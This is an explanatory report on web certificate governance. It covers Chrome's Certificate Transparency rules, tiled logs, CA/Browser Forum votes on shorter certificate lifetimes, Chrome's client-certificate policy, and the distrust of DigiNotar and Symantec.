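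Google could get CAs to log their certificates without a statute or a vote in the CA/Browser Forum, because Chrome rejects unlogged ones. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, unlogged certificates "simply fail to validate", but they are not treated as mis-issued or as a violation of the root program's rules. A law against unlogged certificates would have required someone to find each violation, prove it and impose a penalty. Chrome checks at every connection, and customers of a CA that skipped the logs would soon complain that their sites had stopped working. Hardenize's *Certificate Transparency Policies Diverge with Apple's Update* (2021) makes the same distinction between a formal duty to log, which CAs did not have, and a condition that browsers impose.

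Chrome's requirement alone was enough to change what CAs did for ordinary customers, since few site owners want a certificate that fails in Chrome. But it did not protect users of other browsers from attackers. For almost seven years after Chrome's deadline, an attacker who obtained a false certificate could keep it out of the logs and use it against Firefox users, because Firefox did not check whether certificates had been logged.

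CAs could also go on issuing unlogged certificates for machines that no browser visits. DigiCert had treated logging as necessary only for certificates meant for browsers. It ended this practice on June 1, 2026, according to *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, a post by the certificate reseller Certera. Since June 15, Google has required every CA in Chrome's root store to record each precertificate for a website in at least one approved log before issuing the certificate, whoever will use it. DigiCert told its customers that the rule also covers final certificates, but Google only recommends logging those. The difference matters little, because the precertificate already reveals the certificate's contents and binds the CA.

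Certificate Transparency still has gaps. Firefox does not require timestamps when a certificate leads to a root that the user or an employer installed, so Kazakhstan's equipment could have forged certificates for Gmail without their appearing in any log. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it has not received a fresh list of approved logs for 70 days. Google chose this so that an outdated browser would not reject sites whose certificates rely on newer logs, but people who never update their browser lose the protection.

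### Cheaper logs

Compulsory logging made the logs very large. According to Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability, ease of operation* (2024), the free CA was then issuing more than four million certificates a day, each of which had to go into two logs, and its own log held over 700 million entries. Older logs compute a response to each request, which takes a lot of processing when many people read them.

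The newer design divides the log into fixed files called tiles. Readers download the tiles they need and compute the proofs themselves. Because a tile's contents do not change, ordinary web caches can store copies. In *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, Transparency.dev expects this to make logs easier and cheaper to run. Let's Encrypt built its version, Sunlight, with Filippo Valsorda, who led the design.

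Tiled logs also shorten the wait between a log's promise to add a certificate and the certificate's publication. The timestamp includes the entry's position in the log, so the log has to assign that position before replying. Google and Apple require these logs to add a certificate within one minute, while Apple's rules allow the older kind of log 24 hours.

Google introduced tiled logs gradually because nobody had run one under the load that Chrome's approved logs carry. In *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*, DeBlasio (2025) announced that Chrome would accept timestamps from tiled logs from March 2025, provided that each certificate also had one from the older type of log. By November, three operators were running approved tiled logs on two different programs, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping that condition. Chrome's policy no longer contains it.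 In April 2026, Apple still required one timestamp from the older type of log.

Let's Encrypt has gone furthest and now operates only tiled logs, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. It closed its old logs in stages. Logs are now divided into sections, each for certificates that expire within a certain period, and an operator can shut a section down after that period ends. *Upcoming Let's Encrypt CT Log Changes* (McPherrin, 2026) announced the closure of the 2025 sections of the older log in January 2026. Operators cannot secretly delete individual entries, but once they openly shut down a section, anyone who wants to investigate a CA's old certificates depends on copies that others have kept.

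Engineers have also drafted a format called Merkle tree certificates, which would combine logging with issuance. The CA would keep a log of everything it issued, other organizations would check the log and add their signatures, and each certificate would include an inclusion proof, as the 2011 proposal had intended.

### Someone has to look

The logs give a domain's owner a chance to find a false certificate, but they do not prevent a CA from issuing one. Fina's first certificate for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 went unnoticed in public logs for about 18 months, although Cloudflare runs a CT log itself. The logs made the investigation easy once someone had a reason to begin it.

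Most site owners would rely on a monitor, a service that reads the logs and alerts them when a certificate for their domain appears. DeBlasio warned in February 2025 that monitors without support for tiled logs could start to miss certificates. One monitor, MerkleMap, decided to exclude every log built on Sunlight because of security concerns, according to its *Static Certificate Transparency*. Since Chrome no longer requires a timestamp from an older log, an attacker who targets only Chrome users could record a false certificate in two Sunlight logs run by different operators, and MerkleMap would not warn its customers. Apple's stricter rule would not prevent this, because the attacker does not need the certificate to work on an iPhone.

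Even a browser maker has trouble reading every log. Mozilla collects certificates from the logs for CRLite, the system that tells Firefox which certificates CAs have revoked. In April 2026 John Schanck reported that Mozilla was struggling to keep up with certain older logs run by Google, DigiCert and TrustAsia. Certificates with timestamps only from those logs entered CRLite slowly, "if at all". Schanck found tiled logs much easier to read, so monitors may become more reliable once they all support the new design.

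Outsiders also use the logs to catch minor faults. In December 2025, a question about one certificate led people to discover that several CAs were choosing logs incorrectly. Rob Stradling, who works for the CA Sectigo, then released a tool that checks for this automatically. He announced it in a discussion that Barks (2025) started, *Why didn't apple trust Wyvern2027h1 and sphinx2027h1 ctlog?*. These discoveries do not show what share of false certificates people find, because the ones nobody notices are not counted.

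Root programs can also use the logs' timestamps to phase out a CA. When Google does this, Chrome can keep accepting the CA's certificates logged up to a chosen date and reject those logged later. The CA could backdate a new certificate, but it would also need logs to sign false timestamps. Google can therefore stop a CA's future business without breaking the sites that already use its certificates.

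### Names that owners would rather hide

Anyone who reads the log and finds a certificate for payroll-test.example.com can infer that such a machine probably exists, which helps an attacker choose targets. The owner cannot have the entry removed, because the tree is designed to expose removals.

Chrome has a setting for organizations that want to keep internal names out of the logs. According to Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, only the organization's own members will trust the unlogged certificates. Firefox has a similar setting. These settings have offered less privacy since June 2026, because a CA in Chrome's store must log the precertificate even if the customer's browsers don't require it. Google's rules don't cover private CAs, so an organization can still run one for its internal machines. It can also buy a certificate for `*.example.com`, which covers all names directly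 under example.com without listing them, but anyone who steals the private key can impersonate any machine with such a name.

### Who runs the logs, and who approves them

In October 2019 Chrome and Apple relied on logs from just five operators: Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt. Korzhitskii and Carlsson doubted that five were enough for a system that had grown from about 3 billion entries to more than 7.5 billion in a year. Four of the five were also CAs, so they were helping to keep the public record of their own work.

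Chrome's early policy required every certificate to have a timestamp from one of Google's own logs. Google dropped this requirement for certificates issued from April 15, 2022. In *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy*, Hardenize welcomed the change because Google's logs would no longer be a single point of failure, at least in theory, but thought the system still needed more log operators. Chrome now requires two timestamps on certificates valid for up to 180 days and three on those valid for longer, from at least two operators.

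More operators run logs today, but most large CAs use the same few. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, counted the timestamps in newly issued certificates and found that only Let's Encrypt spread its submissions evenly across the available logs. Google's CA used a mix of older logs, DigiCert used its own logs and Google's, and Sectigo used one of its own and one of Google's. Valsorda designed Sunlight and has an interest in CAs adopting tiled logs, but the replies supported the findings. Stradling confirmed that Sectigo worked from a fixed list, and Freddy Zhang of Google's CA said it expected to start using tiled logs in the second half of 2026.

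These habits weaken the two-operator rule. To hide a false certificate, a CA that runs no logs would need two outside operators to sign timestamps for it without publishing it. DigiCert and Sectigo run their own logs, so either could sign one of the timestamps itself and would need only one accomplice. Chrome's policy requires the two operators to be independent of each other, but not of the CA.

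Browser makers also decide which logs count. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* lets Google include logs at its "sole discretion" and remove one at any time, for any reason. Apple can also reject or retire a log at its discretion. These powers resemble Microsoft's over CAs, but a log is much easier to judge than a CA. Google submits test certificates, checks that they appear on time, and compares the log's tree from different vantage points. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) explains that Google expects a log to be available 99% of the time and its contents to always be correct. An outsider who suspected unfair treatment could repeat most of these tests.

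Separate lists of approved logs can still cause problems for CAs. The certificate that prompted the December 2025 discussion satisfied Chrome but had fewer approved timestamps than Apple requires. Each log also has its own list of accepted roots, and a CA whose root the logs don't accept cannot get timestamps and so cannot serve Chrome's users. CommScope gave this as its reason for leaving timestamps out of its test certificates. Apple requires approved logs to accept every root in its store, but in October 2019 none of the approved logs run by Google or DigiCert accepted them all.

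Mozilla derives Firefox's list of logs from Google's, and Keeler promised plenty of notice if that changed. If Google removed an operator today, new timestamps from that operator would stop counting in Chrome and, after an update, in Firefox. Google also runs a CA and some of the most heavily used logs, so it competes with some of the operators it approves.

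## Changing the rules for every member: shorter certificate lifetimes

An outsider who finds a false certificate in a public log cannot stop browsers from accepting it. The CA has to revoke the certificate, and each visitor's browser has to learn that it did. Either step can fail, so the certificate may keep working until it expires. Browser makers have therefore pushed for shorter certificate lifetimes. Most CAs voted against shorter lifetimes in 2019, but none did in 2025.

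### Why revocation is not enough

A browser can learn of a revocation from a list that the CA publishes, or by querying the CA's server about the certificate. A query tells the CA which site the user is visiting and can delay the page. Clint Wilson of Apple, who proposed the change that members approved in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), argued that a page with content from many domains can require dozens of these queries. Mozilla's CRLite lets Firefox check for revocations without them, but it cannot help if the CA has not revoked the certificate, and CAs do not consistently revoke faulty certificates on time.

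Browsers read the expiry date from the certificate itself, so they need no message from the CA. Expiry also limits problems that nobody has reported. Someone who sells a domain may still hold a valid certificate for it, and could use that certificate to impersonate the new owner. According to Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020), CAs took five years to phase out signatures that used MD5, a weak hash function, because certificates could last five years. Users remained at risk long after researchers had shown that attackers could exploit the weakness.

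Reusing old checks made the problem worse. In 2019 a CA could rely on a domain-control check for 825 days, then issue a certificate valid for another 825. Browsers could accept that certificate about four and a half years after anyone had last confirmed who controlled the domain.

### A vote that CAs could block

Any voting member of the CA/Browser Forum can propose a rule if two other members endorse it. The proposal passes if it wins at least two thirds of the CAs' votes and 50% plus one of the software makers' votes. Abstentions do not count toward either share, but more than half of the active members must take part. A little over a third of the voting CAs can therefore block a rule that every browser maker wants.

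The CAs used that power twice. In February 2017, members voted on whether to cut the maximum lifetime from about three years to about one. Let's Encrypt was the only CA to vote in favor, and 24 voted against, as Helme recounts in *Ballot SC22 Reduce Certificate Lifetimes*. Members then settled on a maximum of 825 days.

In 2019, Ryan Sleevi of Google proposed limiting certificate lifetimes to 398 days. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019), all seven software makers voted for the proposal, but the CAs voted 20 to 11 against it. It failed because it needed 67% of the CAs' votes and got 35%.

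*Ballot SC22* (Bailey, 2019) explains why the CA Entrust voted no. Bailey complained that supporters had offered no comprehensive security analysis, and said that three Forum members had polled their customers and found strong opposition. In DigiCert's poll, 81% of respondents opposed the change and 70% did not automate certificate replacement at all. The poll is good evidence that the change would cause work, but much weaker evidence on whether it was worthwhile, because DigiCert did not ask the visitors to its customers' websites, who would gain most.

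### Apple acts without the Forum

In February 2020, at a Forum meeting in Bratislava, Clint Wilson announced that Apple would impose the 398-day limit through its own root program on certificates issued from September 1, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava, Slovakia, 19-20 February 2020* (2020). Private CAs were exempt. Safari had only about 18% of the browser market, but Helme, in *Certificate lifetime capped to 1 year from Sep 2020*, thought this was plenty, since few businesses would buy a certificate that failed on every iPhone.

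Apple's announcement left CAs confused about the penalty for issuing longer certificates. Clint Wilson's written notice, *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020), came almost two weeks after the meeting. Doug Beattie of the CA GlobalSign replied that the notice, Apple's support article and its root policy all differed. He could not tell whether a longer certificate would only fail on Apple's devices, as an unlogged one fails in Chrome, or would also count as a violation by the CA. The person who answered public inquiries for the Forum was also unsure, and drafted a reply saying that Apple would not penalize CAs. Others pointed out that Apple could impose penalties up to distrust, according to a message in *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*.

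Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla wrote in the same discussion that she would have preferred the Forum to decide, but that "the ball is already rolling". Google announced the same limit for Chrome in June. Google's *Certificate Lifetimes* warned that the company would treat a longer certificate as a critical security failure by the CA. Mozilla said in July that it intended to adopt the limit however the Forum voted. By then, all the CAs in its program had told Mozilla that they planned to comply.

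The Forum voted that month on a package of rules that individual root programs already enforced or were about to enforce, including the 398-day limit. This time 15 CAs voted yes and four voted no, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC031* (2020). Seven of the 15 had voted against the same limit ten months earlier. It is hard to tell from their new votes whether they had changed their minds, because iPhones would have rejected longer certificates even if the package had failed.

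Cisco, which votes as a software maker, supported the shorter lifetime but abstained. Purvis (2020) explained in *VOTING BEGINS* that Cisco worried about the precedent of adopting something the Forum had rejected. The precedent did weaken the CAs' veto. A large root program can impose a rule even if the CAs keep it out of the Baseline Requirements, and a CA that wants every browser to accept its certificates has to meet the strictest program's limit.

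### From 398 days to 47

In 2023 Google proposed a maximum certificate lifetime of 90 days. Sectigo's *Apple proposes 47-day SSL/TLS certificate lifespans by 2029* notes that Google planned to introduce this limit through either a Forum ballot or its own policy. CAs had already learned in 2020 that a browser maker could impose such a limit without them.

Apple proposed a longer schedule with a lower final limit, and Sectigo, Google and Mozilla endorsed it. On April 11, 2025, 25 CAs and all four voting browser makers approved it. Five CAs abstained, and no member voted against it. At least six of the CAs that voted for it had opposed a 398-day limit in 2019.

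The tally does not show how many CAs found the security arguments persuasive and how many saw no point in resisting. CAs may also have had commercial reasons to support the change. They can sell subscriptions that include replacement certificates, so shorter lifetimes need not reduce their income, and they can charge for automation. The Taiwanese CA TWCA abstained because it thought the last step, from 100 days to 47, was "too drastic". According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, TWCA feared that sites unable to automate might give up encryption.

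The schedule also cuts how long a CA can reuse a check of domain control, from 398 days to 10 by 2029. The longest possible gap between the last check and a certificate's expiry will then fall from 796 days to 57.

### What 1,000 certificates cost to renew

An organization that has 1,000 certificates and replaces each one only when it expires makes about 920 renewals a year if certificates last 398 days (1,000 × 365 ÷ 398). If they last 47 days, it makes about 7,770.

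The last column of the table shows a benefit of shorter lifetimes. If a thief steals a private key at a random point in the certificate's lifetime and nobody notices, the thief can use it for half that lifetime on average.

| Maximum lifetime | In force from | Renewals a year for 1,000 certificates | Average time a stolen key stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 825 days | 2018 | 440 | 413 days |
| 398 days | September 2020 | 920 | 199 days |
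| 200 days | March 2026 | 1,830 | 100 days |
| 100 days | March 2027 | 3,650 | 50 days |
| 47 days | March 2029 | 7,770 | 24 days |

If an employee spends 15 minutes on each renewal, the yearly work rises from about 230 hours with 398-day certificates to about 1,940 hours with 47-day certificates, which is roughly a full-time job. The actual work would be somewhat more, because sensible organizations renew certificates before the last day.

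Each cut also reduces exposure by less than the one before, while adding more renewals. For every 1,000 certificates, the cut from 825 days to 398 removed about 214 days of average exposure and added some 480 renewals a year. The cut from 100 days to 47 will remove about 26 days and add some 4,100 renewals. TWCA's objection to the last step is therefore reasonable for an organization that renews by hand. An organization that renews automatically will hardly notice the difference, since most of its work is in setting up the software.

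To make automation easier to get, Google will require every CA in Chrome's store to offer automated issuance and renewal for each type of website certificate it sells. The requirement takes effect on March 15, 2027, the same day as the 100-day limit. It does not help owners of old devices that need a technician to install each new certificate.

### The first step in 2026

The 200-day limit took effect on schedule in March 2026. SSL.com, a CA, had switched to 198-day certificates a few days early, on March 11, according to its article *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. In July, CA/Browser Forum (2026) proposed a ballot to remove an outdated 398-day figure from its separate rules for extended-validation certificates. It expected no disruption because those certificates already had to follow the new schedule.

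The calm start is only modest evidence that site owners are ready for 47 days. At 200 days, they need about two renewals a year, which many can still do by hand. Some have not yet had to change anything. A company that renewed on the last day before the change got a certificate that lasts until mid-April 2027. By then the limit will be 100 days, so the company will skip the 200-day step and renew about four times as often as before.

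### Chrome's rule on client certificates

In an ordinary web connection, only the server presents a certificate. Some businesses also require the connecting machine, or client, to present one, for example when one company's software sends orders to another's. This is called mutual TLS. Every certificate can list its permitted uses, and public CAs used to sell many that listed both server and client authentication.

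Google decided to end this in version 1.6 of Chrome's root policy, published in February 2025. It wants every root in Chrome's store, and every intermediate below it, to serve only websites. The Chrome Root Program's *Moving Forward, Together* (2026) argues that a root used for several purposes has to meet competing requirements. Andrew Ayer had raised a similar concern about CommScope, whose set-top boxes and other devices might have given it a reason to resist new rules for websites.

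The rule takes effect in stages. Since June 15, 2026, Google has required any newly disclosed intermediate under a Chrome root to be for server authentication only. Google originally set the same date for website certificates, as Let's Encrypt's *Chrome Root Program v1.6 and Client Certificates* reported, but later postponed that deadline to March 15, 2027. If Google finds a violation, it normally gives the CA 90 days before Chrome stops accepting new certificates from the affected root. Google expects to finish phasing out multipurpose roots by the end of 2027.

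Chrome passes client certificates to the server, which decides whether to accept them. But Ristić points out in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that a CA may not use a root in Chrome's store for other purposes anywhere. The rule therefore affects companies whose machines never run Chrome. DigiCert (2025) wrote that all public CAs had announced they would stop issuing client certificates for the web because Chrome's program was so important.

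Companies that use mutual TLS have to run a private CA or find another supplier. Salesforce's *Action Required* told customers that some vendors would keep selling client certificates from separate roots, and that Salesforce would start trusting those roots. Google's staff acknowledged the problem at a Forum meeting in late 2025 and recommended X9, a separate certificate system. DigiCert, which reported the recommendation, sells X9 certificates.

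When the Forum met in Houston in March 2026, members still disagreed about whether browser makers or CAs should govern client certificates at all. SSL.com's *Key Takeaways from the CA/Browser Forum F2F in Houston, March 2026* (2026) called the subject "arguably the week's most contested topic".

The rule has also led a small CA to stop issuing website certificates from its own roots. In July 2026 Google told Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, that intermediates under its root broke the rule. The company found seven such intermediates, none of which had issued a website certificate. According to its incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), the company chose to leave the browsers' root programs and had moved all its public website certificates to DigiCert by the end of August. The report also mentions the CA Izenpe, which had asked to postpone the removal of its old root. Google instead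 phased the root out while Izenpe moved its website certificates to an outside provider.

Google sent Firmaprofesional drafts of the policy in 2024 and 2025, but the company replied to neither. It also twice confirmed that it understood the policy and would comply. A commenter on the report objected that Google was now letting the company keep its faulty intermediates until the phase-out, and asked whether a CA could avoid fixing a violation by agreeing to leave.

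### Who gains and who pays

The browser makers can reasonably claim that they shortened certificate lifetimes on behalf of users, whose interests the CAs had outvoted. People who visit websites have no vote in the Forum, but they bear the risk when a stolen key or an outdated certificate keeps working. The browser makers gave specific security reasons, and Mozilla, which has no certificate business to protect, agreed with Google and Apple. The limits also apply to Google's own CA.

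But very little of the burden falls on browser makers. Website owners have to renew the certificates, and the Forum represents them only through CAs, whose interests differ from theirs. In a 2020 reply to Kathleen Wilson, Paul Walsh asked Mozilla to think of website owners as people with limited time and money before adding to their work. Browser makers have little financial reason to stop when the burden of further cuts on site owners outweighs the added protection for visitors. The long schedule helps somewhat, because it leaves time to change course before the limit drops to 47 days if the 100-day limit causes widespread failures.

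The case for Chrome's rule on client certificates is weaker. The rule benefits Chrome's users indirectly, while companies that may never use Chrome have to rebuild working systems. Google imposed it through its own policy, without a vote by anyone outside the company. CAs have some influence over such policies. Google first proposed removing roots after seven years, and extended this to 15 partly because of their comments. Companies that rely on client certificates have no comparable role, although they can write to Google or complain through their CA.

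## Removing an authority after a break-in or repeated errors: DigiNotar and Symantec

A root program's last resort is distrust, a decision to stop accepting some or all of a CA's certificates. Users can hardly do this themselves because, as Grindal and colleagues explain, they often don't know which intermediates depend on a root, and other CAs may have signed certificates for the same organization.

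In 2011 most browser makers dropped DigiNotar, a Dutch CA with about 50 employees, within a week of learning that an intruder had used it to make false certificates. Removing Symantec, one of the world's largest CAs, took 21 months from the start of Google's investigation in January 2017.

### Methods of distrust

Browser makers have four main methods and often combine them.

| Method | What stops working | Who bears most of the cost | Remaining risk |
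|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate blocking | Every site with a certificate from the CA | Site owners and their visitors | Browsers that have not updated still accept the CA |
| Rejecting certificates issued after a date | Only sites that get new certificates from the CA | The CA, which loses new sales | Older false certificates still work, and the CA can backdate new ones |
| Phased expiry | Groups of certificates, one step at a time | Site owners who must replace certificates early | Some suspect certificates work until the last step |
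| Lists of exceptions | Everything that is not on the list | Owners of sites too small to be listed | The CA can still vouch for whatever is on the list |

Immediate blocking can also teach people to ignore error pages, Google warned in 2017, because they see many at once. If only one browser blocks the CA, people often blame the browser.

Google combined several methods to end Chrome's trust in WoSign, a Chinese CA, and its subsidiary StartCom. According to CA/Browser Forum minutes from June 2017, Chrome first accepted only certificates that the two CAs issued before October 21, 2016. It then accepted those certificates only for a list of sites drawn from the million most popular. Google shortened the list over several releases and planned to drop it that September, which would block all the remaining certificates.

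The list spared well-known sites but not small ones. A former StartCom customer later complained on Google's mailing list that Google had destroyed customers' websites to punish StartCom for lying about its relationship with WoSign. The customer said other CAs charged more than ten times as much.

### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites, legally binding electronic signatures and Dutch government services. The official account of the break-in is *Black Tulip*, by Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) at the security company Fox-IT. DigiNotar hired Fox-IT in August 2011, and Fox-IT then continued the investigation for the Dutch interior ministry.

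The intruder reached the CA's signing keys in four steps:

1. On June 17, 2011, the intruder broke into web servers at the edge of DigiNotar's network. At least one ran software with a known vulnerability.
2. By June 29, the intruder had reached computers in the office network.
3. On July 1, the intruder reached the servers that issued certificates. Nobody could connect to these directly from the internet, so the intruder sent the connection through machines already under the intruder's control.
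4. The intruder first tried to make a certificate on July 2 and succeeded on July 10.

An intruder who controlled DigiNotar's servers still needed an active private key to sign a certificate. The company kept its keys in a separate hardware device, and someone had to activate a key with a smartcard before the device could use it. DigiNotar had almost no records of when staff had done this. But some servers had been automatically publishing signed lists of revoked certificates, so the keys for those lists must have been active, and the intruder could use them without a smartcard.

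Fox-IT found weak passwords and unpatched software on DigiNotar's most critical servers, and no antivirus software, according to SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*.

### Six weeks of silence

DigiNotar discovered the false certificates on July 19, when staff repaired a daily check that compared issued certificates with the company's records. It revoked them, hired a security firm and found more over the following week. On July 28 it learned that a computer in Iran had checked whether one of the false certificates was valid. By the end of the month DigiNotar believed it had contained the break-in. It did not tell the public, and it did not formally report the break-in to the police until September 5.

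DigiNotar had missed a certificate for `*.google.com`, which covers Gmail and many other Google services. In August attackers used it against people in Iran. They probably planted false entries in the servers that look up website addresses, so that people who typed Gmail's address reached the attackers' machine. Their browsers accepted the false certificate, so the attackers could have read the traffic or shown a false login page to collect passwords.

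Browsers queried DigiNotar's server to check whether the company had revoked the certificate, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues used these queries to estimate the number of victims. The queries came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most of a sample of the other addresses belonged to privacy tools that hide a user's location. The queries were the best evidence of the attack's scale, but they give only a rough count of people, since several people can share an address, one person can use several, and some older browsers did not send such queries.

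A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack on August 28 by posting a Chrome warning on a Google help forum. Because of pinning, Chrome had rejected a certificate that other browsers accepted. Germany's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. The company revoked the certificate on August 29, seven weeks after the intruder made it.

### Removal and bankruptcy

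Mozilla, Google and Microsoft began blocking DigiNotar that week. Browser makers at first exempted the certificates DigiNotar issued under the Dutch state's own root, at the request of the Dutch authorities, who believed the intruder had not reached that part of the system. On September 2, Fox-IT found that the intruder had breached the server that issued those certificates. The government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar the next day, and browser makers ended the exemption.

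Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, but blocking those would not have been enough, because nobody could establish which of DigiNotar's certificates were safe. DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and the intruder had altered the logs. Investigators also found serial numbers that matched no certificate in the company's records. The software may have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one.

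On September 3 DigiNotar's board appointed a director who acted for the Dutch state, and the state took over operations. The telecommunications regulator ended the company's registration for electronic signatures on September 14, and a court declared the company bankrupt on September 20.

The cleanup took longer. Apple updated its Mac software on September 9 but did not protect iPhones until October 13. DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until September 28, and most of its other public certificates were not revoked until November 1. The Dutch tax administration kept using some DigiNotar certificates after that, with extra precautions. Many websites could quickly buy and install a replacement, but the state needed weeks to replace certificates throughout its systems.

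### Symantec's test certificates

Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and also owned the GeoTrust and Thawte brands. In January 2015, Symantec's made up more than 30% of all valid certificates. They accounted for 42% of the certificate checks that Firefox recorded, though Google cautioned that this figure gave extra weight to busy sites.

In 2015 Google found that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec investigated and reported 23 test certificates covering five organizations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found more with a few minutes' work in the Certificate Transparency logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains.

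Symantec had been making test certificates this way since 2009. Most were for unregistered domains, which the Baseline Requirements had allowed until April 2014. But some quality-assurance staff had used old tools to obtain certificates for other organizations' domains without review. Symantec dismissed three employees.

Google required Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016 and to undergo an additional security audit. The audit was meant to check, among other things, Symantec's assurance that its employees had never had access to the certificates' private keys. Logging did not prevent further errors, but it later helped Google decide which certificates to reject first.

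Google also blocked one old Symantec root in December 2015, for a different reason. Symantec had announced that the root would no longer follow the Baseline Requirements (Sleevi, 2015, *Proactive measures in digital certificate security*).

### The partners nobody had checked

In January 2017 the root programs learned of faulty certificates issued by CrossCert, a South Korean company that checked applicants and issued certificates for Symantec. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of Symantec's failures with its replies, describes certificates with unverified domain names, misspelled domains and filler such as "test" in place of an organization's details. Some CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's software, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing those overrides.

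Three other partners, Certsuperior, Certisign and Certisur, had similar powers. Symantec said it had relied mainly on audits to supervise all four, but several of the audits were inadequate. CrossCert had reduced the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. Certisur had never had an audit against the Baseline Requirements. Certsuperior had used an unlicensed auditor until 2016, when a licensed one found untrained staff issuing certificates and no legible certification practice statement.

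Symantec closed the partner program, which Mozilla considered a swift and comprehensive response. Mozilla also thought the other partners had avoided CrossCert's errors by luck. But Mozilla had itself failed to object after Symantec's own auditors reported serious faults in 2015, including employees with unauthorized power to issue certificates.

### 127 certificates or 30,000?

On March 23, 2017, Google announced that, based on Symantec's explanations, the problem had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. Symantec replied the next day that it had mis-issued only 127, that this had caused "no consumer harm", and that Google had singled it out for errors that all major CAs made. *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google* reproduces the company's statement.

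Google seems to have counted every certificate that depended on the partners' unreliable checks, while Symantec counted only confirmed errors. In answers to Mozilla that April, Symantec listed the partners' certificates that were still active: 10,603 from CrossCert, 4,430 from Certsuperior, 13,521 from Certisign and 2,935 from Certisur. They add up to 31,489, close to Google's figure.

Symantec had by then reviewed 4,316 of Certsuperior's certificates and found errors in 228, or 5.3%. Some were only spelling mistakes, but in other cases Symantec lacked documents to support the information in the certificate. If all four partners had made errors at this rate, about 1,700 of their active certificates would have contained errors. This estimate is rough, because Certsuperior may not have been typical and Symantec did the review itself. It suggests that more than 127 certificates contained errors,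 but far fewer than 30,000.

Google's broader concern was still justified, because Symantec could not show that anyone reliable had checked the applicants for tens of thousands of certificates, even if most of those certificates were accurate.

### Google's first proposal

Google initially proposed that each new version of Chrome accept a shorter maximum lifetime for Symantec's certificates, from 33 months in Chrome 59 to nine months in Chrome 64. New certificates could last at most nine months, and Chrome would stop displaying the organization's name for Symantec's extended-validation certificates for at least a year. According to Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017), the plan looked as if it would paralyze Symantec's business.

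Site owners found the plan confusing. Under the announcement's wording, Chrome would apply the limit to a certificate's full lifetime, so Chrome 61 would reject a two-year certificate even if the CA had issued it the week before. Andrew Ayer, who later found CommScope's errors, noticed that Google's technical description instead applied the limit to the time since the certificate was issued. Ryan Sleevi told readers to follow the technical description.

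Some site owners wanted Chrome to show gentler warnings first. Sleevi replied that browsers would keep sending cookies and other private information over the suspect connections. Corey Bonnell later made much the same objection to warnings in Kazakhstan. Another commenter accused Google of hurting innocent customers when it could have made Symantec repeat its checks under proper supervision. Symantec argued that its largest customers, including banks and hospitals, were missing from the debate because they rarely let employees discuss security in public.

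### The final timetable

On May 19, Google replaced its plan with one that was easier on customers, according to Markham's post to Mozilla's mailing list, *Google Plan for Symantec posted* (2017). An outside CA would check applicants and issue certificates for Symantec while Symantec built a new system. Those certificates could have normal lifetimes if the outside CA had redone all the checks, and extended-validation certificates would keep their special display. Companies could set Chrome to accept the older certificates on their own machines.

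Kathleen Wilson doubted the need for an outside CA, because the worst failures had come from Symantec's outside partners. Google's conditions partly addressed this concern. They required the outside CA to have been trusted for at least two years and to accept full responsibility for any errors.

Google published its final dates on July 27.

| Step | May 2017 plan | Final plan |
|---|---|---|
| Outside CA takes over issuance | August 8, 2017 | December 1, 2017 |
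| Chrome rejects certificates issued before June 2015 | August 31, 2017 | April 17, 2018 (Chrome 66) |
| Chrome rejects certificates issued before June 2016 | January 18, 2018 | April 17, 2018 (Chrome 66) |
| Chrome rejects everything else from Symantec's old system | No date | October 23, 2018 (Chrome 70) |

The June 2016 cutoff followed from the logging requirement, since a false certificate issued before then might not be in any log. Google therefore rejected the oldest certificates first, the reverse of its approach to WoSign.

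Mozilla had wanted to reject the older group on December 1, 2017, and asked its mailing list whether to go ahead without Google. The replies are in *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* (Markham, 2017). Alex Gaynor argued that any organization could replace a certificate in four months and that CAs should not profit from delay. David Ross recalled that dropping DigiNotar had not caused a disaster. Jakob Bohm answered that removing DigiNotar had been much less risky because it had served mainly one country. J.C. Jones pointed out that Chrome's many users would remain exposed until April whatever Mozilla did, and that Mozilla would have to explain why sites that worked in Chrome failed in Firefox.

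Mozilla adopted roughly the same schedule as Google. This was probably sensible, though it meant that the most cautious large browser determined the timing. Browser makers could justify the disruption of blocking DigiNotar by pointing to an attack in progress, but nobody had shown that criminals were exploiting Symantec's errors.

### The sale and the last deadline

Symantec chose DigiCert as its outside CA and then sold it the whole certificate business, so Symantec never had to prove that it could run a trustworthy new system. By November 2017, DigiCert was preparing to start replacing Symantec's certificates on December 1 (DigiCert, 2017).

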